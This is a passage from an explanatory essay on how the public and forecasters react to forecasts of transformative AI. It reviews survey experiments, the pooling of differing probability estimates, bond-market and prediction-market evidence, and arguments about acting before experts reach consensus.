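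Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested political messages instead of forecasts. They published the plan for their experiment in advance, then surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, and the rest read nothing. The table gives the effects of the statements in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

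| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no significant change |

The pessimistic statement persuaded more people that politicians should act, but it did not make people more willing to sign a petition calling for action. None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to AI. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

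### Why the results differ

Menon and Zhang varied a date, Aoki and colleagues varied a share of jobs, and Battiston and colleagues varied a political argument. The fictitious politician who made that argument also promised policies, such as protecting workers, so respondents who then asked for intervention may have been repeating what they had just read. Unlike newspaper readers, these respondents also had to answer questions about the politician's statement correctly before continuing.

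The studies also differed in size. If Menon and Zhang's four groups were equal, each had about 610 people, and a difference of less than 5 or 6 points between two of them on a yes-or-no question could be due to chance. Battiston and colleagues had at least 2,650 people in each group, enough to detect differences of about 3 points. The smaller study would probably have missed the 4-point effect of their balanced statement. Menon and Zhang's results are therefore good evidence that a nearer date has no large effect on the public, but they don't rule out a small one.

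People may also have already expected a near date. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that in surveys by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organization, the median American adult expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in only two years. Someone who already expects AGI by 2025 learns little from a forecast for 2026.

The public's timelines depend heavily on the question asked. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public expected this much later than AGI, although it is a much easier standard. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) found that only 28.4% of 1,026 respondents in Sweden thought AI would ever do all types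 of jobs as well as humans. Many people probably make up a date when asked for one in a survey, and they may not connect it with what they believe about their own job.

The results are consistent with each other if people slightly revise vague beliefs when they hear from experts, especially beliefs about the distant future, but seldom connect those beliefs with their own lives or a particular policy. The experiments don't establish why people would respond this way.

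### Why people dismiss forecasts

One explanation is that transformative AI sounds absurd. The absurdity heuristic is the habit of judging a claim by how strange it seems. In 1913, prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for his "absurd" claim that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this example in a passage that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. Yudkowsky argues that over the last few centuries, people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by calling things absurd. This is hard to establish because people remember the strange predictions that came true and forget most that did not.

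Alexander doubts that anyone can do without the heuristic, since every argument eventually reaches a premise that people accept only because the alternative seems ridiculous. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a building that he described as the height of a New York skyscraper and the length of Ireland. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, but he would still have had to assume that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. If he had checked their construction costs, he would still have had to assume that they had no secret technology.

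People can still check whether they dismiss claims too soon. Alexander suggests tracking how often their predictions come true, because someone who finds that a third of their "1%" events happen is calling too many things absurd. He also suggests asking why a claim has come up. A random number between one and a million needs no explanation, but a government's $500 billion plan, such as Neom, does. He thought Neom could be explained by people's fear of contradicting the ruler. Someone who finds transformative AI absurd should likewise be able to explain why so many AI researchers take it seriously.

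People may also accept a low probability and then treat it as zero. Alexander once surveyed a forum about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), he reports that frequent users, many of whom had paid for cryonics, gave it a 12% chance of working, while a comparison group with no interest in it gave it 15%. Alexander concluded that the comparison group had read 15% as "probably not" and didn't consider it further. But some of them may not have wanted to be revived, or may have had better uses for the money.

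He made the same complaint about news coverage of the coronavirus in early 2020. Journalists who passed on experts' reassurances seldom asked how confident the experts were, so readers could not tell a 1% risk from a 20% risk. UnHerd compares this to Russian roulette, which gives a player an 83% chance of survival. The researchers in the three AI experiments did not vary the forecast's probability, so the experiments can't show how often people round 10% down to zero.

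Researchers have tested psychological distance more directly. According to construal level theory, people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, so a near danger should feel more urgent. Menon and Zhang based their study on this theory, but the near dates had little effect. In the study by Aoki and colleagues, the expert figures influenced estimates for ten years ahead more than those for one year ahead. Respondents may have been less sure about the distant future, or they may have assumed an undated figure referred to the long run.

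Personal experience with AI seems to make the danger feel closer than a forecast date does. Hartley and colleagues found that in March 2026 the average American worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not. Each additional ten hours of use per week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even among workers in similar occupations. These workers may be learning what AI can do by using it, or people whose work is easiest to automate may have more use for it.

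Many people also distrust whoever makes the forecast. Only 23% of American adults in 2023 trusted AI companies to put safety ahead of profits, according to *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. Some caution about experts is also reasonable, since Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. But distrust of companies does not show why people dismiss forecasts. Aoki and colleagues deliberately left out who had produced their figures, and Menon and Zhang did not test the effect of the experts' credibility. A researcher could test whether distrust is the reason by attributing the same forecast to a company's chief executive, a university professor and a known skeptic.

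Failed or revised forecasts could reduce trust as well. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned about Ebola and quoted an official projection of a million cases by the end of the year, but there were about 30,000. In February 2020 she urged people to prepare for the coronavirus, and this time the danger was real. Alexander does not count the Ebola warning as a failed prediction, because she had said only that the outbreak might become that bad. He adds that warnings like hers may have helped contain the epidemic.

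How much a false alarm should reduce trust in a forecaster depends on what the forecaster said. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster's "20%" warnings are equally likely to come true 20% of the time or only 2% of the time. After five of them fail to come true, she should still think there is a 27% chance that the forecaster is reliable. Now suppose the forecaster says "this will happen", and the listener thinks such statements are equally likely to come true 90% of the time or 20% of the time. After a single miss, the chance that the forecaster is reliable falls to 11%. A journalist who changes "might" to "will" can therefore make a forecaster lose more trust after a false alarm than the original wording would have.

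This could easily happen with AI, since *AI 2027* has moved its dates both earlier and later, and newspapers exaggerated one of the changes. But none of the three experiments gave people a forecast and then a revision of it, so the damage to trust in AI forecasters is still a guess.

### Believing too easily

People can also accept a forecast with too little thought. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

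Respondents were asked twice for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. They chose from seven broad ranges, and 61% chose the same one both times. The average estimate rose by only about 6 points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change in opinion because the ranges were so broad.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The newcomers also became much more confident in their answers.

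People who know less can reasonably learn more from an hour's discussion. But anyone who had read the book's title could have predicted which side Soares would take, so his arguing for a high risk was not itself evidence. A newcomer should have raised her estimate only if his arguments were better than she expected. Without a similar evening led by a committed skeptic, nobody can tell whether the newcomers responded to the quality of the arguments or would have followed any good speaker. Some may also have felt pressure to agree, even though the survey was anonymous.

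The audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. Its median estimate of 50% was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although that question did not assume that companies would go unimpeded. People who attend such a talk meet others who came for the same reason, and may treat their agreement as evidence. Skeptics can do this too. Alexander worried that readers who already thought Neom was ridiculous would treat his mockery as further evidence, when he had only reacted to Neom as they had.

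Vivid scenarios can mislead readers because added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to be true. If a scenario has six steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only a 26% chance. A reader who finds every step plausible can easily conclude that the whole story is likely. A detailed scenario can still show how an outcome might come about, as long as the reader does not mistake it for the full range of possible futures.

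How people imagine AI may also affect their forecasts. In *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat and Ladak found that people's forecasts about AI varied with their politics, how readily they saw human qualities in nonhuman things, and how much they attributed minds to those things. Someone who talks to a chatbot as a friend may expect a different future from someone who uses it as a search engine, even if both know the same facts about AI.

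People can also drop the uncertainty around a number when they repeat it. The figures that Aoki and colleagues used were originally estimates of the share of work or jobs "exposed" to automation. The 14% was the lowest of several scenarios, and the 47% came from a study published in 2017, well before ChatGPT. The researchers changed "exposed" to "replaced" for clarity and gave neither a source nor a date. They explain these choices openly, but their respondents saw only a percentage, and many still moved their own estimates toward it. A claim that AI will replace 47% of jobs is easier to judge if you know what the original study measured, by when, and how far its other estimates differed.

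### How to recognize reasonable doubt

People can doubt a forecast for good or bad reasons and reach the same conclusion. To tell the difference, a reader can ask whether the doubter responds to evidence, applies the same standard to claims they like, and can name something that would change their mind. The same questions apply to people who believe the forecast.

Some economists have responded to evidence about AI by changing their forecasts but not their view of its present effects. According to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, most economists still see little sign that AI is disrupting the job market, but they have begun to take seriously that it soon could. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania said that he did not think the disruption had happened yet but that it was coming.

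People often apply different standards to good and bad news. In the Swedish survey, 82.6% of respondents expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted the respondents into three groups by their patterns of answers. The largest group, at 47%, mostly expected the benefits and doubted the harms. Only 11% were in a group skeptical of both. A person can reasonably expect new medicines without expecting mass unemployment, since finding a drug is easier than replacing a workforce. But someone who dismisses the harms because "AI is just hype" should doubt the medicines too.

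A useful answer to "what would change your mind?" describes something that could happen before the forecast comes true. "I'll believe it when I see it" is not useful, because by then the forecast is no longer needed. The answer should also be specific enough for a friend to check.

Three hypothetical people have followed the subject since 2024. The first is a nurse whose doubt passes all three tests. She read that year that AI would replace nurses by 2026, and gave it a 2% chance because her hospital takes years to install new software and a chatbot can't turn a patient over in bed. She said she would reconsider if any hospital in her region ran a ward with half the usual staff. None has, so she still expects to keep her job for now. But AI has become so good at writing up patients' notes that she has raised her estimate for 2040 from 15% to 30%. She also doubted a salesman who promised that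 the same software would end all her paperwork within a year, though she wanted to believe him.

A newspaper columnist wrote in 2024 that AI was a fad because it could not do serious mathematics. After AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, he wrote that contests prove nothing. When it began to solve open research problems, he wrote that mathematics had never been the point. He ignores AI companies' warnings because they have products to sell, but quotes their promises about curing cancer. When readers ask what would persuade him, he says he will know it when he sees it. He fails every test, but that doesn't make transformative AI any more likely, and his prediction that the world will look much the same in 2030 could still come true.

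The third person is a software engineer who expects AI to do all her work by 2029. She takes every impressive new model as proof that she is right. When a model disappoints, she concludes that the companies are hiding something better. She demands controlled studies from skeptics but repeats anecdotes from podcasts herself. So far she passes only the last test, because she has told her friends that she will move her date back five years if the length of the tasks AI can complete doesn't double by next December.

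## How a forecaster should weigh other people's skepticism

A forecaster who gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036 will meet skeptics who say 2%, and others who say nobody should give a number. The forecaster should first answer those who reject all numbers, because if they are right, both the 40% and the 2% are worthless.

### The case against numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments relying on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They don't mind academics making such forecasts or companies using them. But they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability only with past cases, a theory or a good track record.

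Car insurers estimate risk from past cases, and choosing a different reference class of drivers might change their estimates by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor see no suitable reference class for extinction by AI. They think animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that data about AI itself have a similar problem. Extrapolating from the trend in deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low risk estimate, but the trend would describe today's AI, not the future systems people worry about.

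A theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. The nearest equivalents for AI are estimates like biological anchors, which Narayanan and Kapoor think rest on far shakier assumptions than the asteroid estimates do.

A forecaster with a good record might ask people to trust an estimate without an explanation. But a record can hardly show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other rounds anything below 1% up to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell from Brier scores which is better. If both answered the same questions, luck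 would affect them equally and tens of thousands would be enough, though that is still impractical.

These objections are weaker against forecasts of when AI will arrive. A forecaster's 10% estimates can be tested on other questions. If someone gives each of 30 unrelated events a 10% chance and is right, there is only a 4% chance that none of them will happen. If the true probability of each event is 1%, that chance is 74%. Past cases also give some guidance about dates, as in Davidson's semi-informative priors, although his estimates for 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%. The complaint about theory applies almost as strongly to forecasts of dates, because forecasters use biological anchors mainly to estimate them.

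Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, and think that predicting some milestones correctly is evidence of skill at predicting others. They object to how people define the milestones. For example, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but the question defined parity by exam results in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they considered a poor guide to whether AI can replace workers.

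### From "we can't know" to "it won't happen"

Scott Alexander answers the general objection to numerical probabilities in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He argues that a probability doesn't indicate how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. So does a coin that you know is biased, if you don't know which way, even though you know much more about the fair coin.

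Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they doubt that the numbers help. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which bewildered experts who considered 15% enormous. Alexander thinks words are worse than numbers, because "very unlikely" can describe both reaching Pluto by 2050, which would take great luck, and reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new laws of physics.

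A forecaster can give a probability and also describe the evidence behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Someone might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, the share among the visible sides. But three sides are hidden, so the die could have anywhere from one to four stars. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it will not. Of two people who both say 25%, one may have plenty of evidence on both sides and the other hardly any.

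People who say the future is unknowable often go on to act as if they knew it. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander describes the mistake as moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He says people did this for years with AI timelines, treating an unknown date as a distant one. He was responding to Tyler Cowen, who argued that society should "take the plunge" because nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. Alexander's counterexample is that if a 100-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what it was going to do.

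Alexander goes too far when he says that total ignorance about a statement means giving it 50%. Transformative AI could arrive by 2036, between 2037 and 2060, or later if at all, and these can't each have a 50% chance. But he is right that people who call AI unpredictable usually know enough to reject 50%, and that they should use what they know to choose another number.

A skeptic who refuses to give a probability has not given a low one, so a forecaster whose own estimate is 40% has no reason to average it with zero. The skeptic's arguments may still be a good reason for the forecaster to give a wider range.

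### How to combine 2% and 40%

Suppose a third person respects both the forecaster who says 40% and the skeptic who says 2%, and wants a single number. The arithmetic mean is 21%. The geometric mean of the odds is about 10%: the odds are 2 to 3 and 1 to 49, and the square root of 2/3 × 1/49 is 0.117, which is a probability of 10%. People can also give the two views unequal weights that add up to 1:

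combined odds = (forecaster's odds)^(forecaster's weight) × (skeptic's odds)^(skeptic's weight)

| Weight on the forecaster | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 21% | 10% |
| 75% | 30.5% | 22% |

The arithmetic mean suits a dispute about which of two models is right. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil held a written dialogue about when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Their median answers were 13, 4 and 40 years, respectively. Erdil gave a 50% chance that models based on growth in computation captured most of what matters. If they did, he would roughly agree with Cotra, and if not, he expected a much longer wait. Someone who divides the question like this should estimate the probability of the forecast event in each case, then take the arithmetic mean, weighted by how likely each case is.

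The geometric mean suits people who have studied the same evidence and may each have misjudged it. Lohn suggests a version of it, called logarithmic pooling, for experts who have read the same articles and reached different conclusions. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after averaging. If the forecaster and the skeptic both learn something with a likelihood ratio of 3, each triples their odds, and the combined odds triple too. With the arithmetic mean, updating first and then averaging gives 36%, but updating the 21% average gives 44%.

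Each method is vulnerable to a different kind of overconfidence. If the skeptic said one in a million instead of 2%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.08%, while the arithmetic mean would still be 20%. But in a group of ten, one enthusiast who says 99% keeps the arithmetic mean near 10% even if the other nine say zero.

Neither average is right when forecasters have separate evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start at 8%, and unrelated discoveries bring each of them to 40%. Each discovery has a likelihood ratio of about 7.7, so the two together justify 84%. Any average would stay at 40%. In Lohn's example, two independent experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If both started from 50%, each has found evidence against a catastrophe, so their combined estimate should be about 4%.

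A forecaster should decide how much weight to give someone's opinion for reasons that a person who disagrees could accept, such as a record on similar questions or access to better information. Cotra gave the most weight to a colleague who had usually turned out to be right when they disagreed. She also thought Kokotajlo was one of the few people whose views in 2020 about how AI would develop had been better than hers. But she suspected that he assumed anything he could see how to build was only a few years away, and he admitted that he had underestimated practical delays. A forecaster can likewise trust one person about algorithms and another about how quickly companies will use them.

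Agreement with the forecaster is a bad reason to give someone's estimate extra weight. A forecaster who gives a friend more weight because the friend also says 40% is only giving more weight to their own opinion. Choosing the weights before hearing the estimates helps avoid this. If there is no good reason to prefer a weight of 25% over one of 75%, reporting a range of 5% to 22% is more honest than reporting 10% alone.

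### Ten people with one argument

Suppose ten skeptics say 2% and one forecaster says 40%. If all eleven get equal weight, the geometric mean of their odds gives 2.7%. With ten forecasters at 40% and one skeptic at 2%, it gives 33%. But if the ten who agree are only repeating one argument, the answer should be close to 10% in both cases, because each side has made one argument.

Statisticians use a simple formula for the partial overlap that is more common in practice:

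effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same mistake. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 count as about 1.1 independent opinions, and even at 0.5 they count as only 1.8.

Nobody can measure this correlation for forecasts of transformative AI, but a forecaster can ask how many people would change their minds if one argument failed. Ten believers who all extrapolate from METR's graph of task lengths would have to reconsider together if METR found a serious error in it. Ten skeptics who all rely on a century of steady economic growth also depend on a single argument. A chip engineer, a hospital manager and a neuroscientist with three unrelated doubts deserve more weight than ten people who share one doubt.

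Some forecasters say that they defer to others. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander estimates a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2034. He adds that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and prefers Eli Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. Anyone who treats Alexander, Lifland and Kokotajlo as three independent sources is therefore counting some of the same reasoning more than once.

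Agreement can also grow without new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in a future tournament could start from the published medians and adjust them slightly. Their answers would then be closer together, which an outsider might mistake for a growing consensus.

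### What the skeptic doubts

A forecaster can learn more from a skeptic's reasons than from the skeptic's 2% forecast, because different doubts affect different parts of the forecaster's own calculation. For example, the 40% forecast might combine a 60% chance that somebody builds capable enough AI in time with a two-thirds chance that it then spreads fast enough to transform the world by 2036.

| The skeptic's doubt | What the forecaster should change | Result |
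|---|---|---|
| Speed: progress will slow down first | the 60%, perhaps to 30% | 20% |
| Deployment: companies and hospitals will adopt AI slowly | the two thirds, perhaps to one third | 20% |
| Definition: the AI described would not be transformative | the wording, with a separate forecast for the skeptic's definition | still 40% for the original event |
| Trust: one of the forecaster's sources is biased | whatever that source added | the forecast as it was without the source |

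If a skeptic convinces the forecaster about both speed and deployment, the forecast falls to 10%. But showing only that hospitals are slow to adopt AI doesn't tell the forecaster when AI will be able to do the work.

Doubts about speed often come as a slogan, that every exponential curve eventually levels off. Alexander accepts this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), but objects that it doesn't say when. He asks skeptics to offer a model of what will slow AI down or, failing that, to use Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process of unknown cause will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In one version, the chance that a trend that has lasted t years will continue for at least x more is:

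t ÷ (t + x)

Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The rule then gives a 22% chance that the trend stops within two years and a 41% chance (7 ÷ 17) that it lasts another ten. The rule is crude, but it replaces the slogan with a number that people can debate. The result depends heavily on the starting date. A skeptic who thinks a new trend began two years ago gets only a 17% chance of ten more years.

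Alexander forecasts deployment separately from capability. Once AI can do 90% of knowledge work, he gives a 25% chance that it will be doing half of that work in less than three years, and a 50% chance in less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs, but he expects AI to be faster because it has spread faster so far and can help companies install it. If a historian persuaded him that AI would take 20 years too, he should change his estimate of this delay but not the 2034 date.

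### Interest rates and betting odds

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices might reveal what well-informed people really expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI, whether they think it will make everyone rich or kill everyone. People who expect to be rich have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Lenders must then offer more interest to attract savings. In the simplest version of the theory:

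real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + γ × growth in consumption

A real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If impatience adds 1%, there is no risk of extinction, γ is 1, and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%.

In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. But low rates are much better evidence against near-certainty than against a modest probability. Suppose investors think AI might raise growth to 30% a year in 20 years. With the numbers above, the 30-year rate should be about 12% if they are certain of it, 5.1% if they give it a 50% chance, and 3.3% if they give it a 10% chance, which is hard to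 distinguish from 3%.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the theory itself, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who expect AI merely to make today's goods cheaper have little reason to save, but those who expect it to produce cures that nobody can buy now have a reason to save more, because a dollar may be worth more in 2045 than today.

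Studies of how bond markets react to AI news have not settled the matter. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that long-term US bond yields fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means investors expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. In 2026, they extended the study to 30 releases up to December 2025. Yields fell mainly around the releases that forecasters treated as good news about the rate of AI progress, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts.

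Perhaps investors expect growth but fear that other people will get the benefits, so they buy safe bonds to protect themselves. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, co-written by the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions whether falling yields mean lower expectations of growth. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. With those releases included, the overall effect on yields is hard to distinguish from zero. Bond prices may well contain information about AI, but economists don't yet agree on whether a rise or a fall means that transformative AI is coming sooner.

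Investment in AI companies is a clearer sign of confidence. Sarma and colleagues count it as useful evidence because investors risk their own money. But revenue from help with ordinary programming can pay for a data center, so the people who finance it needn't expect transformative AI.

Prediction markets let people bet directly on when transformative AI will arrive, but they work badly over long periods. Suppose a contract pays $1 if transformative AI arrives by 2036, and the market price implies a 15% chance. A trader who thinks 10% is right can bet against it by paying 85 cents for a 90% chance of getting $1. The expected profit is about 6% over ten years, while a bond paying 4% a year would earn 48%, so the trader buys the bond and the price stays too high. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to bet on it, since they couldn't collect their winnings.

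### Wide distributions

Lasting disagreement may be a reason for a forecaster to widen their range of dates, whatever it does to the average. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. He notes that even forecasters known for early dates are very uncertain. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

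A wider distribution over when transformative AI will arrive can raise the chance of an early date as well as a late one. Suppose two people both have a median of 2060, but one has an 80% range of 2046 to 2084 and the other has one of 2035 to 2148. If both use a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of waiting time, the person with the narrow range gives about a 0.2% chance that it arrives by 2036, and the person with the wide range gives 11%. A skeptic who says that nobody can predict technology decades ahead therefore has a reason to accept something like Karnofsky's 10%.

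Averaging forecasters' medians hides their disagreement. The 2023 medians of 4, 13 and 40 years average 19 years, which suggests a distant event even though one of the three forecasters saw a 50% chance of it happening within four years. Averaging the probabilities they assign to each year is better because it keeps the early and late possibilities.

Some critics accept the uncertainty but doubt that a forecast this wide is useful. "Sometime between 2029 and 2126" sounds to most people like having no idea, and a forecaster who gives a range that wide is hardly ever wrong. Others think that someone who has studied the arguments closely should defer very little to experts, particularly if many of those experts have not studied them. A forecaster can partly answer the first complaint by giving the dates by which transformative AI has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving. The second is harder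 to answer, because how far to defer depends on whether the forecaster's judgment is better than other people's, and people often disagree about that too.

### Reporting two numbers

A forecaster can report two views separately. An independent view is what they conclude from the evidence and arguments, without giving weight to the mere fact that other people disagree. An all-things-considered view also takes other people's opinions into account. The forecaster in the example might have an independent view of 40% and, after giving the skeptic a quarter of the weight, an all-things-considered view of 22%. Other people's arguments should inform both views, so if the skeptic points out a real mistake in the calculation, the 40% should change too.

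The all-things-considered view is the better guide for the forecaster's own bets because it uses more information, but people who combine forecasts need the independent view. Suppose the forecaster tells the skeptic only the 22%, and the skeptic gives it equal weight with their own 2%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 7%, whereas using the forecaster's independent view would have given 10%. The skeptic has counted their own doubt twice, once directly and once through the forecaster. If everyone in a large group reports only the view they reached after deferring, the first few opinions can spread until nobody can tell how many people examined the evidence.

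Few people can separate the two views completely, because much of what they know about AI came from people with strong opinions. But they can still say where they deferred. Alexander says he chose later dates than Kokotajlo's partly because he could not fully follow the argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow progress, and partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons". A reader who follows that argument knows which part of his forecast to adjust.

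## Whether to act before the experts agree

A forecaster who has settled on a probability still has to decide what to do about it. A skeptic who says to "call me back" once a mature field agrees is proposing a policy of doing nothing until then. Whether that policy is right depends a lot on what people lose by waiting, and not only on whether the forecast is sound or the skeptic's doubts are reasonable.

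### Two practical replies

Karnofsky gave three reasons for rejecting the policy. One was that publicizing a claim helps expose its flaws, and the other two were practical.

He thought there might be no time for a field to form. He feared that transformative AI would arrive like a slower COVID-19 pandemic with higher stakes, in which anyone who studied the best available analysis could see that something big might be coming, but institutions would not recognize it. Every extra year of preparation would be valuable. He also compared AI to a sped-up version of climate change. If greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science did not exist yet, waiting decades for the field to emerge before trying to cut emissions would be a very bad idea.

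On Karnofsky's timeline, if a mature field takes until 2041 to agree and transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in each year between 2036 and 2060, there is about an 18% chance that it arrives before the experts agree. Sarma and colleagues also consider waiting for consensus unworkable, because experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the question.

Karnofsky compares transformative AI to two dangers that turned out to be real. Someone who thinks of the 2014 Ebola outbreak instead, which stayed far smaller than officials had projected, may feel less urgency. His reply should therefore persuade only people who already give transformative AI a sizeable probability and think early action would help.

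Karnofsky's other reply came from his years at GiveWell, which looks for the charities that help people most per dollar. People told him that if he always demanded randomized trials and robust data, he would miss some of the best opportunities, which tend to be less obvious. He agreed, and suggested testing any standard of evidence by asking whether it would fail in the cases where one would most want it to succeed. People who ignore every claim that lacks a consensus can never be among the first to act on an enormous problem. To avoid that, he accepted some risk of deluding himself. He still considered the lack of consensus a good reason to search hard for mistakes, including a bias toward inflating one's own importance.

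However, every standard of evidence leads to some mistakes, and a looser one lets in more false alarms. Suppose someone hears 100 alarming claims that lack a consensus, and two are true. A person who rejects them all is right 98 times but misses both real dangers. If careful investigation rules out 90 of the false claims and neither of the true ones, ten claims remain, each with a 20% chance of being true. If it rules out only ten of the false claims, 90 remain, each with about a 2% chance. Karnofsky's approach therefore works only for people who are good at finding flaws in such claims.

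### Being right nearly every time

Scott Alexander describes several characters who follow what he calls "heuristics that almost always work". One is a security guard who stops checking noises at night because they are almost always the wind. The guard is right 99.9% of the time but is no more useful than a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it.

In another of Alexander's stories, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm, for which she punishes them. Others secretly consult a rock with the words "The volcano is not erupting" written on it, and she promotes them. An adviser who always predicts no eruption has a 96% chance of making no mistakes in a 40-year career, so a perfect record is little evidence that an adviser could see an eruption coming.

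Alexander's main worry is false confidence. A person who is 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may become 99.999% sure after hearing several experts all agree. But if the experts only applied the same rule of thumb, their agreement is not evidence (it has a likelihood ratio of 1), and the person should have stayed at 99.9%.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and forecasting, objects in *Rock is Strong* that real skeptics are not right 99.9% of the time. For example, a futurist who gave almost no chance to any big change would have lost badly on cryptocurrency. Mowshowitz still thinks that expecting no big change is a good starting point, and imagines the best superforecaster keeping a rock with that rule written on it on the desk, as a reminder not to get overexcited.

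Mowshowitz adds that warnings can do more harm than good. In another of Alexander's stories, a forecaster in a port town never predicts a hurricane, while his rivals sometimes do. If a hurricane follows only 2% of the rivals' warnings, Mowshowitz thinks the town should keep sailing, but at 20% it should fire the forecaster who never predicts one. If canceling a voyage costs a tenth as much as losing the ships, canceling makes sense only when the chance of a hurricane is above 10%. Mowshowitz accepts that the calculation is very different if the "hurricane" is an AI that could kill everyone.

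### What waiting is worth

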